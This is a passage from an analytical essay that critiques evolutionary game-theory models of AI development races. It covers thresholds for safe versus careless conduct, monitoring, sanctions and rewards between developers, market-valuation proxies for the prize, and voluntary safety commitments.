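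The result also depends on whether one developer's setback harms the other. The payoff of two AU developers racing each other does not change with γ, so neither suffers from the other's setback. If their setbacks were instead independent and either one ruined both developers, the chance of keeping the prize would fall from 1 − p_r to (1 − p_r)². At s = 1.5, the group threshold would drop to 0.18 and the copying threshold to 0.71. The innovation zone would shrink by almost half, and most of the range it lost would fall within a larger dilemma zone.

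### Whether finishing sooner means earning more

The case for leaving some short races unregulated depends on the innovation zone, which depends on how the model calculates payoffs. Two AU developers who avoid a setback split the same 10,000 as two AS developers. But in the model, each AU developer's payoff is 75 per round, compared with 50 for each AS developer, because the 5,000 share is divided by 67 rounds rather than 100.

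The following calculation uses Han and colleagues' assumptions but is not from their work. It counts what a developer earns over the whole race, again leaving out b and c. Two AS developers get B/2 each, and two AU developers expect (1 − p_r)B/2 each, so carelessness is never better for the group, however fast it is. Safe conduct spreads when B/2 > (1 − p_r)(B + B/2), so the copying threshold is 2/3 whatever the speed advantage. There is no longer an innovation zone, and the dilemma zone covers every risk from zero to 67%.

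Including market income and safety costs restores only a very small innovation zone. In the worked example, two AS developers earn 5,100 each over the race, and two AU developers would earn 5,133 each without a setback, so carelessness benefits the group only if the risk of a setback is below 0.65%.

Fernández Domingos and Han avoid the issue by adding up payoffs over a number of rounds that does not depend on how fast anyone develops. Being faster helps a player beat its rival but does not make the prize more valuable to the pair. Mutual carelessness is still better in their model when risks are low, but only because it saves the cost of precautions, which matters more because their prize is smaller.

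Han and colleagues could reply that time has value and that ignoring it would also be a mistake. In theoretical biology, Cressman and Křivan (2020) similarly criticise classic evolutionary games for assuming that all interactions take the same time, and Křivan and Cressman (2022) report that unequal durations can change which behaviour evolves. An average per round makes sense for developers who start another, equally valuable race as soon as one ends, as a company that releases a series of similar products might.

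It is much less suitable for a race to dominate a field, where the prize equals 2,500 rounds of market income and may be available only once. The usual way to value an earlier reward then is to apply a discount rate. If a safe race takes three years and a careless one takes two, the earlier prize is worth 5% more at an interest rate of 5%, whereas the model makes it worth 50% more. The group threshold would then be 1 − 1/1.05, or just under 5%, instead of 33%. A higher rate might be right for a technology that would save many lives every year, but each field would need its own argument.

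### Harm to people outside the race

The innovation zone also depends on whose welfare is counted, and the game's formula for the group threshold includes only the developers' welfare. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han and colleagues write that rules for short races should balance the speed of innovation against "the risk of its negative externalities", meaning harm to third parties.

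It is simple to add, although this calculation too is not in their papers. Suppose that each developer's setback costs outsiders H times B/(2W), the prize income of a safe developer, on the same per-round basis. In multiples of B/(2W), an AS developer in a safe pair contributes 1 to welfare, and an AU developer in a careless pair contributes s(1 − p_r) − p_r·H. Safe conduct is then better overall when

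p_r > (s − 1)/(s + H).

At s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33 if outsiders suffer no harm, 0.20 if H = 1 and 0.04 if H = 10. The copying threshold is 0.78 in all three cases, because developers who imitate profitable rivals ignore the effects on anyone else. When the harm to outsiders is ten times a safe developer's share (H = 10), nearly all of the innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma zone.

One possible reply is that developers would bear much of the harm. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* argues that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first and most directly on its developers and immediate users. If the developer that suffers a setback bears all of the additional harm H, its expected payoff falls and others are less inclined to copy it. Both thresholds then decline, and the copying threshold becomes (3s − 1)/(3s + 2H).

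| Size of the additional harm | Safe conduct is better above | It spreads above, if outsiders bear the harm | It spreads above, if the developer bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| H = 1 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| H = 10 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The reply is therefore partly right, since carelessness spreads much less readily when developers pay for the damage. But it does not help the argument for the innovation zone, which shrinks equally in both cases. Users are not players in this game either, and the same paper acknowledges that existing models leave out the social context of AI development, including how users respond to the risks.

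A stronger defence is that outsiders also gain from successful AI. The team's article in The Conversation mentions better cancer diagnosis and climate modelling among the benefits that heavy regulation could delay or prevent. If each developer that avoids a setback also brings outsiders a benefit of G times B/(2W), multiplied by s when it develops faster, the group threshold becomes (s − 1)(1 + G)/(s(1 + G) + H). With G and H both equal to 10, the threshold is 0.21, compared with 0.04 when only the harm counts. But this defence also relies on the per-round average. Over a whole race, a careless developer that succeeds brings outsiders the same benefit as a safe one, only sooner, so how much risk is justified depends on the value of the time saved.

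## Long races: reciprocity, monitoring and the case for allowing risk

If the worked example takes a million steps instead of 100, the prize of 10,000 is worth 0.01 per step, compared with market income of 4 per step. Finishing first then hardly matters, because developers earn nearly everything from the products they sell along the way. Han and colleagues use a million steps to represent a long race, and so does *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*.

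### Three thresholds

Without the prize, and with nobody detected, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU | Rival is CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **AU** | 2.4(1 − p_r) | 2(1 − p_r) | 2(1 − p_r) |
| **CS** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An AU rival overtakes a CS developer in the first round, and the CS developer plays UNSAFE from then on. The first of a million rounds has a negligible effect on the CS developer's average payoff, which is therefore π_UU, the one-round payoff when both developers play UNSAFE.

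The group is better off safe when π_SS > (1 − p_r)π_UU. With π_SS = b/2 − c and π_UU = (1 − p_fo²)b/2, this becomes

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)).

CS is risk-dominant over AU when π_SS + π_UU > 2(1 − p_r)π_UU, or

p_r > 1/2 − (b − 2c)/(2b(1 − p_fo²)).

The threshold for CS is always half the group threshold (0.25 and 0.50 in the example). An AS developer does much worse, because it stays slow and loses market share to an AU rival in every round. It spreads against AU only when 1 + 0.6 > 4.4(1 − p_r), which requires a risk above 0.64.

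When the risk is between 25% and 50%, safe conduct can spread even though developers would earn more if everyone were careless. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone of the long race. The dilemma in short races is the reverse, because carelessness spreads even though developers would earn more if everyone were careful.

### Why reciprocity works here

A CS developer that is overtaken for one round loses the whole prize in a short race, but in a long race it loses 1.4 once, the difference between 0.6 and 2. It then matches its rival's speed and keeps half the market.

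Length has this effect in repeated games generally. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments in which each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. When that chance was 10%, matches averaged ten rounds, and tit-for-tat and a more forgiving version of it could thrive. At 75%, most matches ended after one round, and cooperation collapsed.

The comparison is imperfect, though. The same paper lists the biologist Robert Trivers's conditions for reciprocal altruism, one of which is that mutual cooperation yields a higher payoff than mutual defection. In the long race, that holds only when the risk exceeds 50%. Below that level, retaliation is a weak punishment. At a risk of 40%, a lone AU developer among CS developers earns 1.2 per round, while the CS developers earn 1 from each other.

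CS still has the advantage at a 40% setback risk because it earns 2 when it meets AU, while AU earns only 1.2. The two behave identically after the first round, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption that the setback risk applies to AU but not to a CS developer that copies it.

A reciprocator can also do well in shorter races if it starts UNSAFE instead of SAFE. Fernández Domingos and Han add a strategy that does this and then copies its rival, so an AU developer cannot get ahead of it. When Pham and colleagues reconstructed that model, AU was the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10%, the unsafe-opening reciprocator at 60% and CS at 90%. The drawback is that two such reciprocators copy each other's UNSAFE choices for the whole race.

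### The case for promoting risk

At a risk of 40%, developers in an all-AU population earn an average of 1.2 per round, and those in a safe population earn 1. With 100 developers, β = 0.1 and rare experiments, the population is all CS about 73% of the time, all AS 13% and all AU only 14%. (AU would be even rarer without AS. When AU is absent, AS and CS behave alike, so AS sometimes replaces CS by chance, and AU can then easily take over from AS.) Average income is therefore about 1.03, well below the 1.2 of an all-AU population, so a regulator who wanted to maximise developers' income would encourage them to skip precautions.

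Han and colleagues conclude that long races in this zone call for promoting unsafe behaviour, which they describe as "speedy innovation". They are more cautious in their popular account in The Conversation, where they call long races "AI marathons" that need regulation less urgently and warn that regulation could keep these races from reaching their potential.

But two AU developers are better off than two AS developers only because each saves the safety cost c, not because they innovate faster. They complete 50% more steps per round but sell no more, because the market has a fixed size and two equally fast developers split it equally, whatever their speed. The speed advantage s therefore does not appear in the group threshold. With no detection, that threshold is 2c/b. If a government paid for all precautions, the threshold would fall to zero and carelessness would never be better for the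 group.

An argument based on innovation would need a market that grows with progress. Suppose two AU developers shared a market of 6 rather than 4, in proportion to their speed. Each would earn 3 before setbacks, and the group threshold would rise to 0.67. Han and colleagues do not model such growth, so their long-race result is about whether precautions are worth their cost to developers. As in short races, the result leaves out harm to everyone else.

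### What happens if reciprocators bear the risk

If a CS developer bore the setback risk when it copied an AU rival, as the model's stated rule implies, its payoff against AU would be 2(1 − p_r), and the test for risk dominance would become

1 + 2(1 − p_r) > 4(1 − p_r),

which gives p_r > 0.50. This is the group threshold, and the same happens for any values of b, c and p_fo. The range in which CS makes the population too safe for its own good disappears.

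At a risk of 40%, with the other settings unchanged, the population would be all AU about 76% of the time in the long run, instead of 14%. Developers would mostly be taking risks already, so there would be little need to promote risk-taking.

The team's later work assumes that the loser of a race suffers no setbacks. This makes some sense for a disaster caused by the final product. It makes less sense in a race so long that hardly anyone expects to reach the end, because the accidents that matter would come from products already on the market.

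Even with the exemption, the model produces a loss of income only when developers experiment so rarely that the population is nearly always uniform. Under the replicator equation, CS and AU instead settle into a stable mixture in which the share of CS is 2p_r, or 80% at a risk of 40%. Everyone then earns 1.2, the same as in a population made up entirely of AU developers, because CS developers earn 2 whenever they meet an AU rival.

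### Monitoring

Detection had almost no effect in short races because it did not affect the prize. In long races, it affects nearly all of a developer's income. The next table gives the thresholds in the worked example for several values of p_fo, under the original assumption that CS bears no setback risk.

| Chance of detection per round | Safe is better for the group above | CS spreads above | AS spreads above |
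|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.11 | any risk |

AS benefits most from monitoring, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its careless rival is caught. Above a detection rate of about 49%, AS spreads even if carelessness carries no risk of a setback, so reciprocity is no longer needed. Two careless developers lose the market only when both are caught, which happens with probability p_fo², so light monitoring barely changes what is best for the group.

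The group threshold eventually falls because detection makes a careless population poorer, not because monitoring prevents accidents. When both developers are caught, nobody uses either product and the income is lost. At a detection rate of 71% or more, safety is better for developers at any risk of a setback, and the range in which the population is too safe disappears. Developers are no richer as a result, since a safe population still earns an average of 1.

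This is why Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring in some long races. At a setback risk of 10% and a detection rate of 60%, two careless developers would earn 1.15 each, but AS spreads and developers earn 1 each instead. Where the risk of a setback is high, they found that an intermediate level of monitoring gave the highest average payoff, probably because heavy monitoring helps AS but hurts CS, which also gets caught when it retaliates.

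The recommendation depends on the penalty for being caught being brief and forgivable. The team's harsher rule cuts off a developer's market income for much of the remaining race. Under that rule, any chance of being caught has the same effect in a very long race as certain detection in every round, and safe conduct earns more and spreads. A regulator might achieve more by making sure customers remember violations than by inspecting more often. The calculation also assumes that inspections cost nothing and never find a careful developer at fault.

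### Shared setbacks and larger races

Setbacks that also hit a safe rival matter more in long races than in short ones, because the rival now has something to lose.

| Share of the rival's payoff lost (γ) | Safe is better for the group above | CS spreads above | AS spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Carelessness spreads more easily when it also harms safe developers, because their losses make others less likely to copy them. Han and colleagues count this as good for social welfare, since it increases carelessness in the range where carelessness raises their welfare measure, and conclude that there is less need for regulation.

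That conclusion depends on the group threshold staying at 0.50, which it does only because two AU developers never harm each other in the model. If either one's setback ruined both, safety would be better for the group above a risk of 0.29. CS would spread above the same level, but AS would spread only above 0.61. An industry without reciprocators would then be too careless at risks between 0.29 and 0.61, so collective setbacks would strengthen the argument for regulation.

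Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors in such filings are partly a legal precaution and give no probabilities. But the danger Anthropic describes would affect humanity, not only one developer or developers as a group.

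Adding developers to a long race widens the gap between the risk at which CS spreads and the risk at which safety improves group welfare. With N developers and no detection, the first threshold stays at c/b, while the second is Nc/b. In the example, CS spreads above a risk of 25%, but three developers are better off careless up to 75%, and four or more are better off careless at any risk short of certainty. This happens because the model gives each new developer its own safety cost but keeps the market the same size, which is a poor description of a growing industry.

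### Which kind of race is frontier AI?

To apply these results, a regulator has to know whether B/W is far above or far below b. Multiplying both by W gives an easier comparison, between the prize and total market income during the race. In the short version of the worked example, the prize is 25 times total market income. At 1,000 steps it is still 2.5 times as large, and the race still behaves much like a short one. The case for promoting risk arises only beyond about 9,100 steps, when market income exceeds three and a half times the prize and the threshold for CS falls below the group threshold.

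Stock market valuations are a rough proxy for the prize. The IPO price Anthropic set in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and its run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to the company's filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the quarter's adjusted operating margin, a measure of income after costs, at 11%.

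| Measure of Anthropic's income | Per year | Years needed to equal $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue, times four | $68 billion | 22 |
| Run-rate revenue | $81 billion | 19 |
| Third-quarter adjusted operating profit, times four | about $7.4 billion | about 200 |

OpenAI looks similar. It was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), and its president, Greg Brockman, put third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion, according to Blake (2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). At that rate, it would take about 31 years of revenue to match the valuation.

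Safety is the only cost in the race game, so b is closer to profit before safety spending than to revenue. But even if b is set to revenue, which makes the market look as large as possible, Anthropic's race would behave like a short one if it ended within about nine years. At present sales, it would have to last around 80 years for the long-race case for promoting risk to apply.

However, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter alone, according to Mowshowitz. If it rose tenfold and the prize did not, those 80 years would shrink to eight. The company assumes something similar in its own commitments. EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur $451.6 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, well above its current revenue. Most of the remaining $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. This spending does not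 show when the race would end, since a winner would need computers too.

Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI, known as recursive self-improvement, is a better clue to how the company sees the race. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, this plan is the core of the business, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. That sounds like a race for a large prize, but the evidence is one commentator's reading of a document written to attract investors.

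The weakest assumption is that a company's valuation measures the prize, B. A share price includes the value of ordinary future sales, which belong in b, so it may overstate B. It also averages over the chance of losing, so it may understate what a winner would get. If two companies are each worth more than a trillion dollars, investors may expect both to prosper, or they may expect one to take everything but not know which. These beliefs imply different models of the industry, and we can't tell from the valuations which one investors hold.

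There may also be no single prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that institutions could weaken the race through shared safety benchmarks, joint testing or the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits more widely. And a lost lead seems easier to recover than in the model, where a developer half a step behind never catches up. Mowshowitz writes that the quality of Anthropic's models temporarily slipped relative to competitors' in the same quarter that its revenue grew by 45%. If a developer can survive being overtaken for a few months, reciprocity could work even in a race with a very large prize, provided that developers can still catch up near the end.

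## Sanctions and rewards between developers

In a short race, a safe developer gains nothing by copying a careless rival, because it has already lost the lead and therefore the prize. Han and colleagues (2021) let safe developers respond in another way, by changing their rivals' speed. They suggest that a developer could slow a careless rival by reporting it to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate with it. It could speed up a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff.

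The model adds two strategies to AS and AU, the punisher and the rewarder. Both new strategies play SAFE in every round. After any round in which its rival played UNSAFE, a punisher reduces the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α. After any round in which its rival played SAFE, a rewarder raises the rival's speed by s_β and reduces its own by s_α. These changes do not build up, so an AU developer facing a punisher moves at speed s in the first round and at s − s_β in every later one.

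### Sanctions that cost as much as they take

Suppose that s_α equals s_β and that both are smaller than s. After the first round, the AU developer has W − s steps left and covers s − s_α of them per round. The race therefore lasts

r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − s_α) = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

rounds. The sanction slows both developers equally, so the punisher never catches up and the AU developer still takes the whole prize. But the prize now arrives later and is worth only B/r per round to the winner, where it was worth sB/W before.

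Two punishers never sanction each other and earn B/(2W) each, like any other safe pair. Counting only the prize, punishers are risk-dominant over AU when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + B/r),

and dividing both sides by B/(2W) gives

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

With no sanction, r is W/s and the formula gives the earlier copying threshold, 1 − 1/(3s). As s_α approaches s, the race lengthens without limit and the threshold falls toward the group threshold, 1 − 1/s. Han and colleagues write that the condition is easier to meet when r is smaller, but this must be a mistake, since a longer race lowers the threshold and they later recommend the strongest possible sanction. The next table uses s = 1.5 and W = 100.

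| s_α = s_β | Punisher's speed | AU developer's speed | Rounds in the race | Punishers spread above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 395 | 0.50 |

At s_α = 1 the punisher stops its own development, and at 1.25 it destroys some of its earlier work every round. In the model it gives up very little, because it was going to lose the prize anyway. Han and colleagues point out that punishment in ordinary social dilemmas promotes cooperation only when the punisher loses much less than the target. In a short race, by contrast, even a very inefficient sanction helps.

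But the benefit comes entirely from delay, so it depends on measuring success per round. If developers compared their total earnings over a race, the threshold would be 2/3 with or without the sanction, unless the sanction stopped the rival completely.

### Sanctions that win the race

A punisher can do much better if sanctioning slows it only a little. It overtakes an AU rival once s_β exceeds s_α by slightly more than s − 1, the speed advantage of unsafe development. For example, if s_α = 0.2 and s_β = 1, the punisher moves at 0.8 and its rival at 0.5. The punisher then averages about 82 per round, more than the 51 it would earn against another safe developer, because it does not have to share the prize. The AU developer averages 1.5.

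Punishers with sanctions this efficient spread at any risk of a setback, even zero. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, because it suppresses carelessness in the innovation zone, where developers earn more by taking risks. With their settings (a population of 100 and β = 0.01) and a 10% risk of a setback, adding punishers reduces the share of time developers are careless from almost 100% to about 6%, and lowers their average payoff from 69 to about 52.

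Sanctions can cause over-regulation only when the punisher takes the prize or a share of it. These are also the sanctions a developer would most like to use for its own benefit. Sanctions that leave the AU developer in front cannot cause over-regulation, because the threshold never drops below 1 − 1/s, and neither can sanctions that stop both developers.

### Why rewarders are rare and still useful

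Two rewarders each move at 1 + s_β − s_α and split the prize. Against an AU rival, a rewarder has nothing to reward and loses like any safe developer. Rewarders are therefore risk-dominant over AU when 1 + s_β − s_α > 3s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

If help slows the giver as much as it speeds up the receiver, the threshold stays at 0.78. If the giver loses 1.5 steps per round (s_α = 1.5) and the receiver gains 3 (s_β = 3), it drops to 0.44. Two rewarders who help each other then each move at 2.5 steps per round, faster than careless developers. Sharing a safety tool that one company has already built might speed up the receiver by that much more than it slows the giver, but lending out engineers probably would not.

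Rewarders do badly against AS developers, which accept help and give none. In the same example, the AS developer moves at 4 steps per round, takes the whole prize and earns 401 per round, while the rewarder moves backwards and earns 1. The population therefore tends to cycle. Carelessness spreads among AS developers, rewarders can replace careless developers, and AS developers then quickly replace the rewarders.

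At a risk of 75%, the long-run shares of time are as follows, again with 100 developers and β = 0.01.

| Everyone is | Without rewarders | With rewarders |
|---|---|---|
| AU | 96% | 20% |
| AS | 4% | 79% |
| Rewarder | – | 0.2% |

Rewarders are almost never in the majority, but they can help a careless population become safe. In a careless population, AS developers earn more than their careless rivals only once there are about 60 of them. Rewarders need only about 19, because they profit so much from meeting each other. Once rewarders have taken over, AS developers replace them.

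However, the condition in the formula compares only rewarders and AU, so meeting it is not enough to prevent carelessness. At a risk of 0.6, well above the threshold of 0.44, rewarders have the advantage over AU, but the population is still careless more than 99% of the time. This is because AU takes over an AS population about 400 times as easily as rewarders take over an AU population.

### Comparing punishment and reward

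The next table gives the share of time that all developers are careless when s_α = 0.2 and s_β = 1, with the other settings unchanged.

| Risk of a setback | Zone | No incentives | With punishers | With rewarders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Innovation | over 99% | 6% | over 99% |
| 60% | Dilemma | over 99% | 2% | over 99% |
| 75% | Dilemma | 96% | 0.2% | 41% |

Han and colleagues report that punishment suppresses carelessness in a wider range of settings than rewards do. This range includes part of the innovation zone, where carelessness gives developers a higher payoff. Rewards do not suppress carelessness in that zone.

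They found one exception, where an incentive greatly slows the developer that uses it but also has a large effect on the other developer. With s_α = 1.5, s_β = 3 and a risk of 75%, the population is careless about 31% of the time with punishers and 20% with rewarders, because a punisher's sanctions stop its own progress as well as its rival's. At β = 0.1, the figures are about 96% with punishers and less than 0.1% with rewarders. But at that β, a lone rewarder takes over a careless population only about three times in a billion attempts, so no real industry would last long enough to reach these averages.

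Han and colleagues also ran the model with punishers and rewarders together. The results were close to those for punishers alone, because a punisher accepts rewards without giving any and so replaces the rewarders. They conclude that punishment is more likely than reward to emerge if developers are left to themselves.

Their policy advice is to prefer rewards while the risk of a technology is unknown, and sanctions once it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. In the table, however, rewards are harmless at a risk of 10% partly because they hardly do anything, and they do just as little at 60%, where developers need help. If the two risks are equally likely, developers would average about 51 per round with punishers and about 50 with rewarders. Uncertainty about the risk therefore does not favour rewards here, even if only developers' income matters, and counting harm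 to outsiders would favour sanctions.

It is also odd to count continued carelessness in the innovation zone as a success for rewards. When s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, two rewarders earn 126 each per round, while two careless developers would earn 77 each even if setbacks never happened. So developers would be better off rewarding each other at any level of risk, but they fail to do so because AS developers take advantage of anyone who tries.

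Rewards, like the weaker sanctions, help safe conduct spread only if developers compare their earnings per round. If they compared total earnings, rewards would not help, and the only useful sanctions would be those that stopped a careless rival or let the punisher overtake it.

### Who could slow a rival?

A developer can refuse to collaborate with a careless competitor, but this slows the competitor only if it needed the help. A developer can also report misconduct, but the effect depends on whether a court, a regulator or the public acts. Neither sanction gives the developer much control over s_β.

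Lawsuits come closer to sanctions between developers, but it can be hard to tell a sanction from an attack. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later founded its rival xAI, sued OpenAI and two of its founders for allegedly putting profits ahead of the public interest. OpenAI countersued and described Musk's actions as "bad-faith tactics to slow down OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk in bitter legal battle* (2025). A competitor could have filed such a suit out of sincere concern or only to gain time.

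States have more powerful means. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible steps that escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres. Unlike the punisher's rule, this deterrence is triggered by a bid for dominance, so rivals would target a careful project that was far ahead and might spare a careless one that was far behind.

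In the race game, a developer that punishes another loses at most some speed, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence by sabotage could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes.

### Seeing what a rival does

The punisher always knows whether its rival skipped precautions in the previous round, even when p_fo, the chance that the market finds out, is zero. Observation is also a problem for deterrence between states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes stability conditional on each side being able to observe what the other is doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than supporters of deterrence admit. Skipped precautions may be even harder to observe than progress,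 because a properly tested product can look the same as one that wasn't.

Han and colleagues do not model imperfect detection, but it is simple to add. If a punisher notices UNSAFE conduct in a fraction d of rounds, the average speeds become 1 − d·s_α for the punisher and s − d·s_β for its rival. With s_α = 0.2 and s_β = 1, the rival still wins unless d is above about 63%.

False accusations are also a problem because they can help the accuser win. Suppose the same punisher wrongly sanctions an AS rival in one round out of ten. Its own average speed falls to 0.98 and its rival's to 0.90, so the punisher will almost certainly win a race that should have been a tie. Its income from the prize rises from 50 to about 98 per round. Other developers would then copy this punisher, whether or not its mistakes were honest. Two such punishers would slow each other to 0.88, so both would be worse off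 than if neither had accused the other.

### When careless developers strike back

Han and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might interfere with a rival for bad reasons, for instance through a cyberattack, but their model allows only safe developers to interfere. This restriction matters because the AU developer would again be faster than the punisher if it could use the same sanction in return. Each would lose 0.2 in speed by attacking and 1 by being attacked, so the punisher's speed would fall from 1 to −0.2 and the AU developer's from 1.5 to 0.3.

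Researchers have studied this in other games as antisocial punishment, in which defectors punish cooperators. In a public goods game reviewed in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), which players can choose not to join, allowing antisocial punishment brought cooperation back down to about its level without any punishment. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) found that antisocial punishment can also prevent cooperation from evolving when players live in separate groups.

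*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), however, offers some evidence that punishing defectors can work even when some defectors punish cooperators. In its model, players occupy fixed positions and interact with their neighbours. Defectors who punish no one form a layer around the punishing cooperators and shield them from the defectors who punish. A careless company might likewise prefer to leave attacks on safe rivals to others, but this protection depends on the spatial pattern and would not help in a race between two companies.

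Even a fair sanction might make a developer more careless if it puts the developer behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found that players in their experiment were more likely to choose UNSAFE when they were behind, although this was an exploratory analysis and does not establish the cause. An AU developer in the race game can't react this way because it already chooses UNSAFE in every round, but a real company that skips only some precautions could respond to a sanction by skipping more.

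Developers could reduce these problems by agreeing in advance on what counts as a violation. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that sanctioning only developers who break a voluntary commitment also avoids over-regulation.

### What incentives cost an institution

A public institution does not compete for the prize, so it has less reason to accuse a safe developer falsely, but it needs money to provide incentives. Han and colleagues count only the speed that developers lose by providing incentives, but later work on simpler games includes a budget.

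*Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) models an institution that can reward every cooperator, punish every defector, or do whichever is cheaper at the time. If rewards and punishments are equally efficient, it is cheaper to reward cooperators while they are in the minority and punish defectors afterwards. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) uses the same rule to look for the smallest incentive that achieves a given level of cooperation. Both papers assume that the institution knows exactly how many players are cooperating, which for AI safety would require inspections that developers cannot carry out themselves.

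The cheapest policy for an institution may not be the one that gives the highest social welfare. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, define social welfare as the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending. A reward returns some of that spending to the players, whereas a punishment uses the institution's money to reduce the target's income. Their formula implies that, in a population of 100 where both are equally efficient, rewards give at least as much welfare as punishments if each unit of spending changes a player's payoff by about 0.09 or more. The best amount of punishment was often zero. To find a case where it was not, they set the benefit of cooperation at 25 times its cost.

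The results of Nguyen and colleagues support rewards more strongly than the race model does, but for a different reason. Cooperation is always better for the group in their games, so there is no innovation zone and no danger of promoting the wrong behaviour. Punishment does worse in them because it is wasteful.

An institution could also support the developers who enforce safety. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a Prisoner's Dilemma that includes punishers and rewarders, where an institution can subsidise any of the strategies. In simulations where players interacted only with neighbours, paying ordinary cooperators led to no more cooperation than having no institution. Paying punishers, or punishers and rewarders together, raised cooperation the most if the incentives were strong relative to their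 cost. Defectors survived in every case. If this carried over to AI, a subsidy for every company that follows safety rules would achieve less than one for companies that report violations or share safety work. Governments could also pay private regulators for catching unsafe companies, an option that *Both eyes open* (2023) examines.

The effect of a subsidy may depend on who receives it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models an AI provider and the firms that build on its system, found that subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, at the regulator's expense. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models a race between developers, found that helping a weaker developer catch up makes both cut corners if safety work significantly reduces performance. Giving one developer a large enough lead lets it win and still be careful. Han and colleagues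 compared rewards and sanctions in a model where all developers are equally capable, so their results cannot show whether help should go to the leader or to those behind.

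## Voluntary safety commitments

An institution that punishes every careless developer needs to know whether carelessness is harmful, but it rarely knows that when a technology is new. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a rule that would work without this knowledge. Before a race begins, two developers can agree to play SAFE in every round. The agreement holds only if both accept. Only a developer that accepts and then plays UNSAFE faces a sanction, so one that refuses can take risks without penalty.

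If the rival imposes the sanction, it slows the violator by s_β and the rival itself by s_α, as in the team's earlier model of punishers. If an outside institution imposes it, only the violator slows down. Han and colleagues give the European Union and the United Nations as examples of such institutions.

### The five strategies

| Strategy | Accepts an agreement? | Conduct under an agreement | Conduct without one |
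|---|---|---|---|
| PS | Yes | SAFE, and punishes breaches | UNSAFE |
| AS-in | Yes | SAFE, but never punishes | UNSAFE |
| AU-in | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| AU-out | No | – | UNSAFE |
| AS-out | No | – | SAFE |

The names are slightly misleading, because an AS-in developer acts safely only when its rival has also committed. Han and colleagues call AU-out honest, since it never promised anything, and AU-in dishonest. They left out some other strategies, such as a cheat that punishes other cheats, because it would earn less than a cheat that does not punish.

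The next table shows the worked example under these rules at a setback risk of 60%, with s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1. Each entry is the average payoff per round to the developer named on the left.

| | PS | AS-in | AU-in | AU-out | AS-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PS** | 51 | 51 | 72 | 31 | 61 |
| **AS-in** | 51 | 51 | 0.6 | 31 | 61 |
| **AU-in** | 0.7 | 61 | 31 | 31 | 61 |
| **AU-out** | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 61 |
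| **AS-out** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 51 |

### What spreads in each zone

AU-out earns 31 against PS, and PS earns 31 against AU-out, because both play UNSAFE when there is no agreement. The only difference between them is what they earn among themselves, which is 51 for PS and 31 for AU-out. PS therefore has the advantage whenever two safe developers earn more than two careless ones. Counting only the prize, this means

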